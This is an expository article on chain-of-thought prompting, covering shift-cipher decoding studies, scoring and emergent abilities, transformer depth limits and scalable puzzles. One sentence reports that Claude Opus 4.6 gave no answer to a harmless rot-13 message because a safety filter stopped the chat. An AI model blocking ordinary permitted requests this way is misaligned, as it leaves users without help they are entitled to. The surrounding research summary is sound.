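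Prabhakar and colleagues conclude from the number version that GPT-4 had the core reasoning the task needs. They add that it would also have scored 100 per cent on letters if its written steps there had been pure rule-following. The number version does show that GPT-4 could subtract and wrap around at 26. But it is an easier task for a language model, even though the mathematics is identical, because it removes the alphabet and the pull of likely words. Math-CoT supplied the arithmetic and the numbering of the letters, yet GPT-4 still scored well below 100 per cent with it, which suggests that its errors came from converting between letters and numbers or from joining the letters into a word.

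Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B showed similar trends. Llama wrote out steps even with the standard prompt because Meta had trained it on step-by-step examples. Text-CoT raised its score further.

### Probability, memorisation and noisy reasoning

Prabhakar and colleagues describe GPT-4's decoding as a mixture of three processes, each of which predicts a different pattern of scores:

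- **Probabilistic reasoning** favours likely answers, so common words should score higher than nonsense. On rot-13 with Text-CoT, GPT-4 decoded 70 per cent of the strings in the most probable bin and 26 per cent in the least probable.
- **Memorisation** favours problems that are frequent in training text, so rot-13 should score higher than its neighbours. It did, with both Text-CoT and Math-CoT.
- **Noisy reasoning** follows the rule but may go wrong at any step, so larger shifts should score lower. Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25, as min(n, 26 − n) predicts.

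The steps in min(n, 26 − n) are implicit. GPT-4 wrote one line per letter whatever the shift, so any counting from f to s had to happen inside the model before it wrote the s. The recovery at high shifts suggests that it could count the shorter way round the alphabet. It sometimes confused the two directions, which for FDW would mean counting forward three places and getting IGZ. On rot-20 to rot-23, the letters GPT-4 wrote clustered around both the correct shift and 26 minus that shift.

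To check the three influences together, they fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of a correct answer from a weighted sum:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × log-probability of the encrypted string + b₂ × log-probability of the answer + b₃ × frequency of the shift online + b₄ × n + b₅ × min(n, 26 − n)

The answer's probability, the shift's frequency, n and min(n, 26 − n) all had statistically significant effects, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁵, and the fitted curve followed the main trends in GPT-4's scores. But with 12,500 problems, even a modest effect can produce such low p-values, so we cannot tell from them which influence matters most. The evidence for memorisation also depends largely on rot-13, since rot-1 and rot-3 are easy as well as common. Rot-13 has an advantage too, since shifting 13 places forward or back gives the same letter and confusing the directions does no harm.

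Difficulty labels can mislead here, as in the cipher benchmarks. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025), a library of automatically generated puzzles, uses shifts of 15 to 25 for its "hard" Caesar ciphers and 1 to 25 for its easy ones. If steps are counted in the shorter direction around the alphabet, min(n, 26 − n), the hard shifts need 6 steps per letter on average and the easy ones 6.8. The hard setting also uses longer texts and leaves out the familiar shifts, and these changes are more likely than the shift sizes to make it harder.

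### Wrong letters, right answers

Text-CoT lets us compare the letters GPT-4 wrote with its final answer. If it wrote S, T, A and Z, the answer should be STAZ, but a model that favors likely words may write STAY. Prabhakar and colleagues counted how often such mismatches occurred on rot-4 and rot-13, using 100 strings from the most probable bin and 100 from the least probable. The counts below are out of 100.

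| Cipher and strings | Letters right, answer right | Letters right, answer wrong | Letters wrong, answer right | Letters wrong, answer wrong | Total right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rot-4, common words | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 | 53 |
| Rot-4, nonsense | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 | 8 |
| Rot-13, common words | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 | 70 |
| Rot-13, nonsense | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 | 26 |

On rot-13, 55 of GPT-4's 70 correct answers for common words followed a chain with at least one wrong letter. GPT-4 evidently got enough letters right to identify the word. With nonsense words on rot-4, it reached the right answer from a chain with a wrong letter only once, and it gave a wrong answer in 14 of the 21 cases where every letter in the chain was right.

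Whether a string was a common word or nonsense hardly affected how well GPT-4 decoded its individual letters. GPT-4 wrote a fully correct chain for 26 common words and 21 nonsense strings on rot-4, and for 16 of each on rot-13. So the large effect of probability arose almost entirely when GPT-4 put the letters together. The advantage of rot-13 arose there too, since its chains were worse than those for rot-4 but its answers were better. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had two routes to a rot-13 answer, through the written letters and directly from memory, and that the direct route helped to correct faulty chains. The table supports this better than the peak at 13 does. Confusing the direction of the shift does no harm at rot-13, so it could also explain the peak, but it would have improved the letters too.

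They report that, across all shifts, GPT-4's final answers were generally less accurate than the words formed by joining the letters it had written out. In three of the four rows here the final answers were more accurate, so whether its corrections help or hurt overall depends heavily on the shift and the word.

A correct final answer is therefore weak evidence that a model followed the procedure it wrote down. If the test had scored the written letters, GPT-4 would have got 16 per cent instead of 70 on common words in rot-13.

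### Hiding the letters and spoiling the example

Wei and colleagues had found that rows of dots could not replace written reasoning, and Prabhakar and colleagues ran a similar test on ciphers. They asked GPT-4 to go through the same seven lines but write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter. In one version, the solved example had asterisks too. In another, they showed the example first with its letters and then with asterisks, and told GPT-4 to think of each letter without writing it.

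Both versions scored about as low as the standard prompt, so the gain depended on the written letters. This also limits what memory can explain, since the direct route was not enough without those letters. Many of GPT-4's answers were words related to the prompt's wording, such as "encryption" and "decoded", as one would expect if the model had little evidence from the cipher and was relying on likely text.

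Mistakes in the solved example, by contrast, barely mattered. In one test, Prabhakar and colleagues replaced the example's decoded letters with random ones, so the steps read w, a, b, i but the answer was still "stay". In another, the prompt described rot-13 but the example used rot-14. GPT-4 scored about as well as it did with a correct example. It seems to have learned the format, one letter per line, from the example, and the rule from the description and its training.

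This result applies to a model that already knew the cipher and had the correct rule in the prompt. When Li and colleagues left the rule out, their examples were the only source of information about the cipher, and random letters in them would presumably have done much more damage.

### Models that get too few letters right

Prabhakar and colleagues chose their three models because step-by-step prompts improved the models' scores on this task, so weaker models need a separate test. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, compared a prompt that asked for only the answer with one that left the form of the reply open. They gave each model 25 texts of real words and 25 of nonsense words, to encrypt and to decode. With the open prompt, GPT-4o wrote out its letter substitutions when decoding.

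The table gives exact-match scores in per cent for real words, averaged over encrypting and decoding. The answer-only prompt's score comes before the arrow and the open prompt's score after it. The second column shows how often the model got the first letter of its output right across all prompts and shifts.

| Model | First letter right | Shift 3 | Shift 6 | Shift 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87 | 64 → 82 | 11 → 40 | 4 → 34 |
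| Qwen2.5-32B | 49 | 4 → 14 | 0 → 10 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

On shift 9, all five models scored 4 per cent or less when they gave only the answer, and only GPT-4o improved with the open prompt. It was also much better at decoding single letters. Skill at the individual steps therefore predicted the gain much better than the starting scores, which were all near zero. The comparison is rough because each score is based on 50 outputs and the first-letter figures include replies to the open prompt.

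Fifty solved examples without steps helped GPT-4o far less. At shifts of 6, 9 and 12, Musawi and Lu saw almost no improvement in exact match, and the rate of wrong characters in decoding rose slightly, from 55 to 58 per cent. The prompt already stated the shift, so the examples added no new information about the rule.

GPT-4o also had trouble with nonsense, decoding every real-word text at shift 3 with the open prompt but only 28 per cent of the nonsense texts. Musawi and Lu attribute such gaps to contamination, meaning that the encrypted forms of real words appeared in the training data. Prabhakar and colleagues' counts suggest another cause, because GPT-4 often wrote the right letters for a nonsense string and then changed the word.

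### How far one cipher can carry the argument

On shift ciphers, a single model can score near 0 or near 100 per cent with the same rule, and experiments with them can separate influences that usually occur together. But shift ciphers are unusual in ways that may exaggerate some of the effects. A mistake in one letter does not affect the next, whereas a wrong subtotal in a word problem affects everything after it. A misspelt word also usually reveals the intended word, while a wrong number gives no such clue. Models therefore probably recover from faulty steps less often in arithmetic.

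Answer probability also affects performance on other tasks. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to reverse the order of a list of words, and it succeeded 97 per cent of the time when the result was an ordinary sentence and 53 per cent when it was an improbable one. For decoding Pig Latin, a children's word game, the scores were 83 and 28 per cent. GPT-4 answered directly in both tests, so they do not show whether written steps would have reduced the difference.

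### Reasoning models on the same task

Training a language model to reason might have removed the influence of probability. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, using o1-preview, the first public version of OpenAI's o1. OpenAI has since retired o1-preview from its API, according to its *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024).

On shift ciphers, o1-preview scored 92 per cent on the most probable sentences and 47 per cent on the least probable. GPT-4, answering directly, scored 51 and 13 per cent. o1-preview did much better on both, but the gap between them was no smaller, at 2.6 in log-odds compared with 1.9 for GPT-4.

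The influence of familiarity shrank much more. GPT-4 could join the first letters of a list of words 76 per cent of the time, but the second letters, a rare request, only 3 per cent of the time. For o1-preview the figures were 100 and 99.9 per cent. This model also decoded rot-12 about as well as rot-13 when the sentences were probable. It did better on rot-13 when they were less probable, so the near-maximum scores on probable sentences had hidden a difference. It also used far more hidden reasoning tokens on rot-12, even where its accuracy on the two shifts was almost equal. McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why these effects persist. The model may favour likely text as it writes its reasoning, or, when it chooses between chains of reasoning, it may favour those that lead to plausible answers.

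Improbable answers caused a different problem for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. In Musawi and Lu's test, it decoded none of the nonsense texts at shifts 3, 6 and 9. It kept questioning its results because they were not English words, and often reached the output limit without a final answer. DeepSeek-R1 also questioned its results but solved the one nonsense text it was given to decode. Musawi and Lu then asked it five times to encrypt "rakibo zlmqwe" with a shift of three, which gives "udnler coptzh", and it failed every time. Four of the five outputs had the correct letters with two adjacent ones swapped, so R1 had shifted the letters correctly and made its mistake when writing out the word.

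In April 2026, Sweigart (2026, *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*) informally tested several chatbots by giving them one rot-13 message, without instructions, that asked the reader to reply with the name Christopher. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Instant, a fast DeepSeek model and Google's Gemini 3 Pro all decoded it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave no answer because a safety filter stopped the chat. DeepSeek's visible reasoning went letter by letter and checked each result against an English word, much as Text-CoT had prompted GPT-4 to do. The test was about the easiest case of the task because the shift is familiar and the sentence is predictable, so it does not show how the same models would do on nonsense in rot-11.

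## What theory predicts about where gains appear

A gain in percentage points depends on how much a prompt helped and on where the model started, because accuracy cannot go below 0 or above 100 per cent. Help of the same strength on every problem will therefore look largest somewhere in the middle of that scale. Two other things also affect where gains appear: an answer may require many small steps to all be right, and some problems need more consecutive computation than a model can do before it starts to write.

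### Equal help at different starting points

Suppose a model's chance p of solving a problem depends on one number a, its ability on that problem, through the logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a))

Rearranging gives a = ln(p/(1 − p)), so a is the log-odds of success. Suppose a prompt adds one unit to a on every problem.

| Ability before → after | Accuracy (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| −4 → −3 | 1.8 → 4.7 | 2.9 |
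| −0.5 → 0.5 | 38 → 62 | 24 |
| 3 → 4 | 95.3 → 98.2 | 2.9 |

The help is identical in all three rows, but the gain is eight times as large in the middle one. For a small amount of help d, the gain is about p(1 − p) × d, which peaks at p = 50 per cent. Solved examples could therefore seem to help most where a model already half succeeds, even if they were equally useful everywhere.

The logistic curve is a convenient assumption, and it can mislead when a test mixes easy and hard problems. If half the problems have a = −3 and half have a = 3, the model averages 50 per cent, and adding one unit to a on every problem raises the average to only 55 per cent. If every problem had a = 0, the average would also start at 50 per cent, but the same help would raise it to 73 per cent. A model that half succeeds at each problem has much more to gain than one that easily solves half of them and almost never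 solves the rest.

### When every letter has to be right

A seven-letter word counts as decoded only if all seven letters are right. If a model gets each letter right with probability q, and its errors are independent, it gets the word right with probability q⁷. The table compares exact match with a score that gives credit for each letter.

| Letter accuracy (%) | Whole word right (%) | Gain by exact match | Gain by letter credit |
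|---|---|---|---|
| 95 → 99 | 70 → 93 | 23 points | 4 points |
| 50 → 80 | 1 → 21 | 20 points | 30 points |
| 30 → 60 | 0 → 3 | 3 points | 30 points |

The three improvements in letter accuracy are similar in log-odds, at 1.7, 1.4 and 1.3. The last barely changes the exact-match score, although it doubles the model's letter accuracy. The first would matter most to someone who needs correct words, but it barely raises the letter-credit score.

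This model also predicts where the gain is largest. If help adds a little to the log-odds of getting each letter right, the chance of a correct word rises by an amount proportional to q⁷(1 − q), which is greatest at q = 7/8. A language model at that point gets (7/8)⁷, or 39 per cent, of the words right. For an answer of L letters, the peak is at q = L/(L + 1), which corresponds to an exact-match score of 50 per cent for one letter and about 37 per cent for a long text. So equal help on each letter would produce the largest gains for language models that get between a third and a half of their answers right.

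A model needs much higher accuracy per letter to decode longer texts perfectly. It must get 99.3 per cent of letters right to decode half of a set of 100-letter texts without error. Length should therefore hurt unreliable models most, and the cipher results of Maskey and colleagues partly support this. Without solved examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 42 per cent on texts of up to 100 characters and 41 per cent on texts of about 300. GPT-4o fell from 29 to 19 per cent and GPT-4o mini from 23 to 4. But the similarity scores of both GPT models also fell, by 0.10 to 0.12. Those scores would have stayed the same if only the length had changed, so these models probably also made more errors per letter in long texts.

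The assumption of independent errors is wrong for real words, because GPT-4 could often repair them. On common words in rot-13, 16 per cent of its chains had every letter right, which implies a letter accuracy of about 77 per cent if errors were independent, but 70 per cent of its answers were correct. The q⁷ model suits nonsense strings and numbers better.

### Jumps that a scoring rule can create

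Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used the same arithmetic to question reports of emergent abilities, which are skills that small models seem to lack and larger ones seem to acquire suddenly. In their model, the chance of getting one token right rises smoothly with the number of parameters N, as exp(−(N/c)^α) with α negative. The chance of getting all L tokens right is that chance raised to the power L, which can stay near zero over a wide range of N and then climb steeply.

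They tested the idea on GPT-3 family models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Measured by exact match, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped at the largest model sizes. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of token changes needed to correct an answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they generated more test problems, even the small models scored above chance by exact match. The original tests had been too small to detect such low success rates. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, more than 92 per cent of the abilities that earlier researchers had called emergent appeared under exact match or multiple-choice accuracy, two of the benchmark's 39 preferred measures.

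*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) found a similar pattern in 19 models. Scores were near zero for all models trained with less than about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, then rose sharply above that level. The paper suggests that errors accumulating over the steps of each problem could explain the jump, because the last step of some problems was only a simple division.

Several researchers have replied that scoring explains only part of the pattern. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei, who led the work that made chain-of-thought prompting widely known, argues that exact match is often what users want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38, and partial credit for 37 is of little use to them. Wei also shows a task, transcribing words into phonetic symbols, where the performance curve still bends sharply under a continuous measure. Finally, he notes that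 small models do worse with a chain of thought than with direct answering, while large models do much better. This last point matters most for prompts, because a bounded scale can shrink a gain but cannot make a helpful prompt look harmful.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and compared them by their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts its training text. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, the models' accuracy stayed at the guessing rate of 25 per cent until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. The threshold remained when the researchers scored the probability a model gave to the right option. It was less clear with the Brier score, another continuous measure, which improved before the threshold. Du and colleagues argue that this early improvement need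 not mean that a model is getting better at the task.

The strongest evidence for real jumps comes from repeated training. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2025) trained hundreds of small transformers that differed only in their random starting point, then tested them on longer additions than those in training. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that could not. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous error score. In a second experiment, they reset the last layer of the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B in 80 different ways and continued training each copy on data that was one-tenth exam questions. Some copies scored near zero and others at or above 25 per cent. The copies near zero had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, so their scores did not measure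 their knowledge of the subjects.

The criterion that Schaeffer and colleagues used to count jumps is also open to dispute. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models of increasing size that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent. Their formula gives this series a value of 8.5, which is below their threshold, though most readers would call the rise from 20 to 90 per cent a jump.

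All of these studies compare different models, whereas a prompt changes only the input to one model. The arithmetic of scoring still applies to prompts, since exact match hides a small increase in the number of correct letters whatever caused it. The two groups that Zhao and colleagues found suggest that a model may also lack a skill entirely, in which case no change of metric will reveal progress.

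### The cipher gains in log-odds

Maskey and colleagues did not publish log-odds, but their exact-match scores are enough to calculate them. The table compares the prompt with nine exemplars to the prompt with none, on the three ciphers that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini could partly read. The last column uses the compounding model instead. If letter errors are rare and independent, the error rate per letter is roughly proportional to −ln p, where p is the exact-match score, so the ratio of the two −ln p values gives the cut in errors without needing the length of the texts.

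| Model | Cipher | Change in log-odds | Implied cut in letter errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Caesar | 0.69 | 39 |
| GPT-4o mini | Atbash | 0.57 | 26 |
| GPT-4o mini | Morse | 0.56 | 33 |
| GPT-4o | Caesar | 1.53 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | Atbash | 0.41 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | Morse | 0.37 | 28 |

GPT-4o mini's results fit a uniform shift, since its gains ranged from 10 to 17 percentage points but are nearly equal in log-odds. GPT-4o's gains are unequal in log-odds, with the new prompt helping about four times as much on Caesar as on the other two ciphers. Its gain on Caesar is also much larger than the others under the compounding model. Each score is based on 501 texts, so the margin of error on a change in log-odds is about 0.25 to 0.36, too small to account for that difference. Something specific to GPT-4o and the Caesar cipher, probably the model's familiarity with that cipher's shift,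 made the prompt more useful.

The calculation is limited to two related models and three ciphers. The two prompts differed in more than the exemplars, so the shift cannot be attributed to the exemplars alone. A score of zero has no log-odds, which excludes most of the ciphers, and scores near zero give little information because they are rounded to whole percentages. A shift of 0.6 from a score of 1 per cent would turn about 5 correct texts out of 501 into 9, which is too small a change to distinguish from no help at all with these data.

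GPT-4o decoded 12 per cent of the Atbash texts perfectly with no exemplars. If it had been equally accurate on every text, and the texts were 100 letters long, it would have needed to get about 98 per cent of letters right, but its similarity score, which gives partial credit, was only 0.51. It must have read some texts almost perfectly and others very badly, as a model would if it found the rule only some of the time. A single curve for all the texts does not describe such a model, and the model's shift in log-odds is at best an average.

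### What one pass through the layers cannot compute

The models in these experiments are transformers, networks that process all the tokens of a text in parallel through a fixed number of layers. A longer text adds parallel computation but no layers, which matters for problems where each step needs the result of the one before.

Complexity theorists study this difference with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output, and it measures how many operations must happen in sequence. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) also uses circuit depth to tell parallel from serial work. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of the input length. The gates may include majority gates, which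 can count. Counting, sorting and multiplying two numbers are all in TC⁰. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without written steps inside TC⁰. The class NC¹ allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length. Most theorists believe that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, but nobody had proved this when the work described here appeared.

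Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, applied this to evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. They proved that if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable size can answer all such problems directly. They also constructed transformers of constant width, with five layers for arithmetic and four for equations, that solve both by writing out the steps. Each pass builds on the results of earlier ones, so the effective depth grows with the length of the chain.

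They then trained small transformers on these tasks and two others, finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list and computing the edit distance between two strings. Three-layer models trained on written steps were almost perfect at every problem size. Models trained only on final answers mostly scored below 60 per cent, even with up to five layers. Adding layers usually helped the answer-only models, but their accuracy dropped as the problems grew.

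The number of written steps matters as much as their presence. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power grows with the number of steps t(n) that it may take on an input of length n:

- If t(n) grows with log n, the transformer gains little. They could not name a concrete problem where so few steps would help.
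- If t(n) grows in proportion to n, it can follow any finite-state machine, a device that updates one of a fixed set of states with each symbol it reads. A single pass cannot do this for every machine unless TC⁰ equals NC¹.
- If t(n) may grow as any power of n, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

These results assume an idealised form of attention and numerical precision that grows slowly with the input. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, obtained similar results with fixed precision, which is closer to real hardware. They showed that a transformer can reproduce any circuit with T gates by writing T steps. In their experiments, a single layer could learn to add numbers modulo 2 without written steps, since that only requires counting. Combining a series of rearrangements,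 or repeatedly squaring a number, needed either many layers or written steps.

### The ceiling of a task

The theorems so far concern whether a model can solve every problem of a given type. A test measures an average, and a model might fail on a few rare inputs and still score 99 per cent. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, therefore ask how high the average can go. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size can reach on it. They prove three bounds that hold for any transformer, however its developers trained it:

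- **Necessity.** If someone replaces a finished chain of thought with text that does not depend on it, accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling.
- **Depth.** No procedure with a fixed number of passes can closely imitate the chains of a model that scores above the ceiling. The mismatch between the imitation and the real chains is at least as large as the margin above the ceiling.
- **Locality.** Once the chain is complete, a single pass can read off the answer, so all the serial work happens in the chain.

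Their main example uses the 60 even rearrangements of five objects, known as A₅. The model receives a list of n rearrangements and must name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as applying them all in order. Guessing succeeds one time in 60, or 1.7 per cent. A chain that writes the combined result after each item solves the task exactly. If the conjecture about TC⁰ and NC¹ holds at all sufficiently large lengths, the ceiling approaches the guessing rate as the list grows. This value for the ceiling depends on the conjecture, although the three bounds do not.

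He and colleagues trained small transformers on the task without chains, giving them the correct running result at every position as a training signal. Models with two layers could still track only about 8 items, those with four layers about 30 and those with eight about 110. They can track more than one item per layer because a network can combine items in pairs, then combine those pairs, so eight items need only three rounds. Models that learned to write the running result after every item scored 100 per cent at every length up to 128.

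### What the theorems imply for short tests

None of these theorems gives the length at which a real model will fail. Feng and colleagues proved that a model of any fixed depth and reasonable size will fail at some problem length if it answers directly, but that length could be 20 symbols or 20 million. As He and colleagues note, a large enough circuit can store all the answers for any single length. A model that fails on a seven-letter word when answering directly may therefore lack training rather than depth.

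The theorems do not explain GPT-4's failures on shift ciphers, for example. Each decoded letter depends only on its encrypted letter and the shift, so a model could decode all seven letters in parallel and then join them. The task needs hardly any serial computation, yet written steps helped GPT-4 greatly.

Training may also never teach a transformer to solve a problem that it could solve in principle. He and colleagues included a set of rearrangements that shallow circuits can handle, so the ceiling on accuracy is 100 per cent. At 128 items, their models that wrote no intermediate steps reached only 25 per cent. They also trained models to write the running result only after every second item, or less often. These models all did no better than guessing, although a four-layer model could track about 30 items in a single pass and should have been able to combine two.

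The difference is even clearer in larger models. He and colleagues gave Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters the A₅ task in words, on lists of 4 to 16 items. Without a chain, every model scored 3 per cent or less. The models did just as badly on two other collections where the ceiling is 100 per cent, including one in which the order of the items does not matter, so too little depth cannot be the main reason for these failures. With its full chain, Qwen3-32B scored 62 per cent on lists of four items, 29 per cent on eight and at most 7.5 per cent on longer ones. The chain supplied all the depth the task required, but the model could not carry out the steps reliably.

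Complexity classes are also hard to apply to ordinary benchmarks. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) sorts benchmarks by the type of computation they need and reports that written steps help only on the serial ones. It classifies ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, under parity, which asks whether a string contains an odd number of ones, and cites a proof that transformers cannot compute parity. That proof covers only a restricted kind of attention, and Li, Liu and colleagues found that a single layer can learn the task. It is also doubtful that science questions have much to do with parity.

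### Predictions that separate the explanations

The unevenness of the gains could be an artefact of the scale, or it could result from a missing sub-skill or a shortage of serial computation. These three explanations make different predictions.

| Explanation | Size of the gain in log-odds | Partial credit on problems that score zero | Effect of more dependent steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale artefact | About equal at every level of difficulty | Rises with help | None beyond the lower starting score |
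| Missing sub-skill | Near zero until the model has every skill the task needs, then large | Stays at the level of guessing | Shrinks the gain, because errors in each step add up |
| Too little serial computation | Small on parallel tasks and large on serial ones | Depends on whether part of the answer can be found in parallel | Raises the gain at first, then lowers it |

The last cell follows from two opposing effects. Writing out steps lets a model solve longer problems, but each step may introduce an error. Suppose a model answers directly without error up to 30 dependent steps and always fails on longer problems, while each step it writes is right 99 per cent of the time. At 20 steps, a chain of thought would lower its score from 100 to 82 per cent. The largest gain, about 73 points, would come just past 30 steps, where direct answering first fails. The gain would fall to 37 points at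 100 steps and 5 at 300. Testing at only one length could therefore show harm, a large gain or almost no effect.

The cipher results are evidence against the idea that the pattern of gains is purely an artefact of the scale. On Bacon and Playfair, GPT-4o's partial-credit scores stayed at the level of random text with or without exemplars, and its gains on the readable ciphers were unequal in log-odds. A missing sub-skill fits the results better. DeepSeek-R1 went from almost zero to 75 per cent on one CipherBank cipher when the prompt stated the rule, which it had failed to find for itself.

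To isolate the effect of serial computation, a researcher could compare two tasks with the same inputs, length and number of possible answers, where the order of the items matters in only one. Written steps should help much more on the ordered task if they mainly add serial computation, and about equally on both if they mainly help a model use skills it already has. The comparison needs models that can sometimes solve the unordered task without written steps, and the Qwen3 models could not.

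## Puzzles made harder one step at a time

If written steps help most at some middle length, a researcher who tests only one length can miss the gain. Puzzles with an adjustable size let the researcher measure how a model's score changes as the problem grows. A stack of blocks, for example, can be three high or twenty high under the same rules. A program can also check every move and generate new instances, which the model is less likely to have seen in training.

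### Stacking blocks

Blocksworld is a classic test for planning programs. A hand moves blocks one at a time and can only pick up a block with nothing on top of it. Stechly and colleagues focused on an especially easy version, where every block starts on the table and the goal is one stack in a stated order. The model only has to find the bottom block and add the others in turn. They generated 261 of these problems, with stacks of 3 to 20 blocks, while their solved examples covered stacks of only two or three blocks.

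The table shows the percentage of problems solved. The last three prompts contain examples with written steps and are ordered from most general to most specific.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0 | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| Exemplars that justify every action, for any planning problem | 6.9 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
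| Exemplars that take all stacks apart and rebuild them, for any Blocksworld problem | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| Exemplars written for this exact class of problem | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

GPT-4 started with the lowest score and gained the most, more than 55 points. It needed the written steps to improve this much, and stayed below 9 per cent when given exemplars of the same class without them.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that only the most specific prompt kept anything like this improvement, but in their results the general algorithm gave GPT-4 most of the gain and worked better for Claude than the specific prompt did. The models could evidently skip the first half of the algorithm when there were no stacks to take apart, which is a modest form of transfer.

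Accuracy fell steeply as the stacks grew taller than those in the solved examples, whichever prompt the models received. Fast Downward, an ordinary planning program, solved every problem. Stechly and colleagues also tried self-consistency, which samples several chains of thought and takes the most common answer. With the most specific prompt, this lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score from 40.6 to 24.5 per cent. On most questions the model produced five different plans, so the choice among them was usually random.

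### Coin flips, last letters and arithmetic

The same study enlarged three tasks from earlier work on chain of thought. In the first, a model reads who flipped a coin and who did not, and says whether the coin is still heads up. In the second, the model joins the last letters of a list of words. In the third, it simplifies a nested expression such as 3/(9 − (5 + 1)), in which every intermediate result is a single digit. The table gives GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy in per cent, averaged over all sizes.

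| Task | Sizes tested | Question only | "Let's think step by step" | Exemplars with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 1 to 28 people | 56.4 | 95.7 | 98.9 |
| Last letters | 1 to 20 words | 10.0 | 52.5 | 51.1 |
| Arithmetic | 1 to 29 operations | 24.1 | 56.1 | 50.4 |

Only the coin task showed much transfer to longer problems. With exemplars, GPT-4 Turbo made no mistakes on one to four flips and stayed above 90 per cent accuracy until about 30 flips. On the other two tasks, the gain shrank quickly as the problems got longer. Small changes to a task also mattered. With exemplars, the model scored 27 per cent when it had to join last vowels instead of last letters.

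When Stechly and colleagues told the model that every intermediate result in the arithmetic was a single digit, its score without written steps rose from 24.1 to 45.6 per cent. Adding "Let's think step by step" then lowered the score by about three points, whereas without the single-digit hint it had raised the score by 32.

They interpret these results as pattern matching, in which exemplars change the style of a model's output and this is enough to solve problems that closely resemble the exemplars. The last-letter task gave some support to this interpretation. On long lists, step-by-step answers were correct no more often than direct ones, but they were closer to the correct string by edit distance, with the right letters in the wrong order or number.

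They also tested whether small slips could explain the failures in arithmetic. All five models they tried correctly answered all 118 single-digit sums that have a single-digit result. From this, they concluded that the models had failed to learn the procedure from the exemplars. But simplifying a long expression also requires finding the innermost bracket and copying the rest correctly, and the 118 sums did not test either skill.

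Another possible reading is that the better prompt revealed a skill the model already had, in line with Wei and colleagues' view that a standard prompt gives only a lower bound on ability. This fits the coin task well, since "Let's think step by step" contains no procedure and still raised accuracy from near guessing to 96 per cent. It fits the block-stacking results less well, because the phrase did almost nothing there and the successful exemplars spelled out the method. The fading gains do not show whether the model already had the skill, because occasional errors that add up over many steps would also cause them.

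### Apple's four puzzles and three regimes

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple applied the same design to reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its long reasoning switched on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without long reasoning. They used puzzles because exam results were hard to interpret. Given the same total number of tokens, the two kinds of model did about equally well on a set of 500 maths problems, but reasoning models did better on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and the gap was wider on the 2025 exam. The gap might have widened because the 2025 exam was harder, or because less of it had leaked into the training data. People had scored higher on the 2025 exam, which points to leakage.

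The four puzzles were:

- **Tower of Hanoi.** The solver moves a pile of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one.
- **Checker Jumping.** Red and blue checkers in a line swap sides by sliding or jumping into a single empty space.
- **River Crossing.** Actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present.
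- **Blocks World.** The solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

They collected about 25 answers from each model at each size, and a simulator checked every move. Averaged over the puzzles, the results fell into three regimes:

1. On small puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens.
2. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better.
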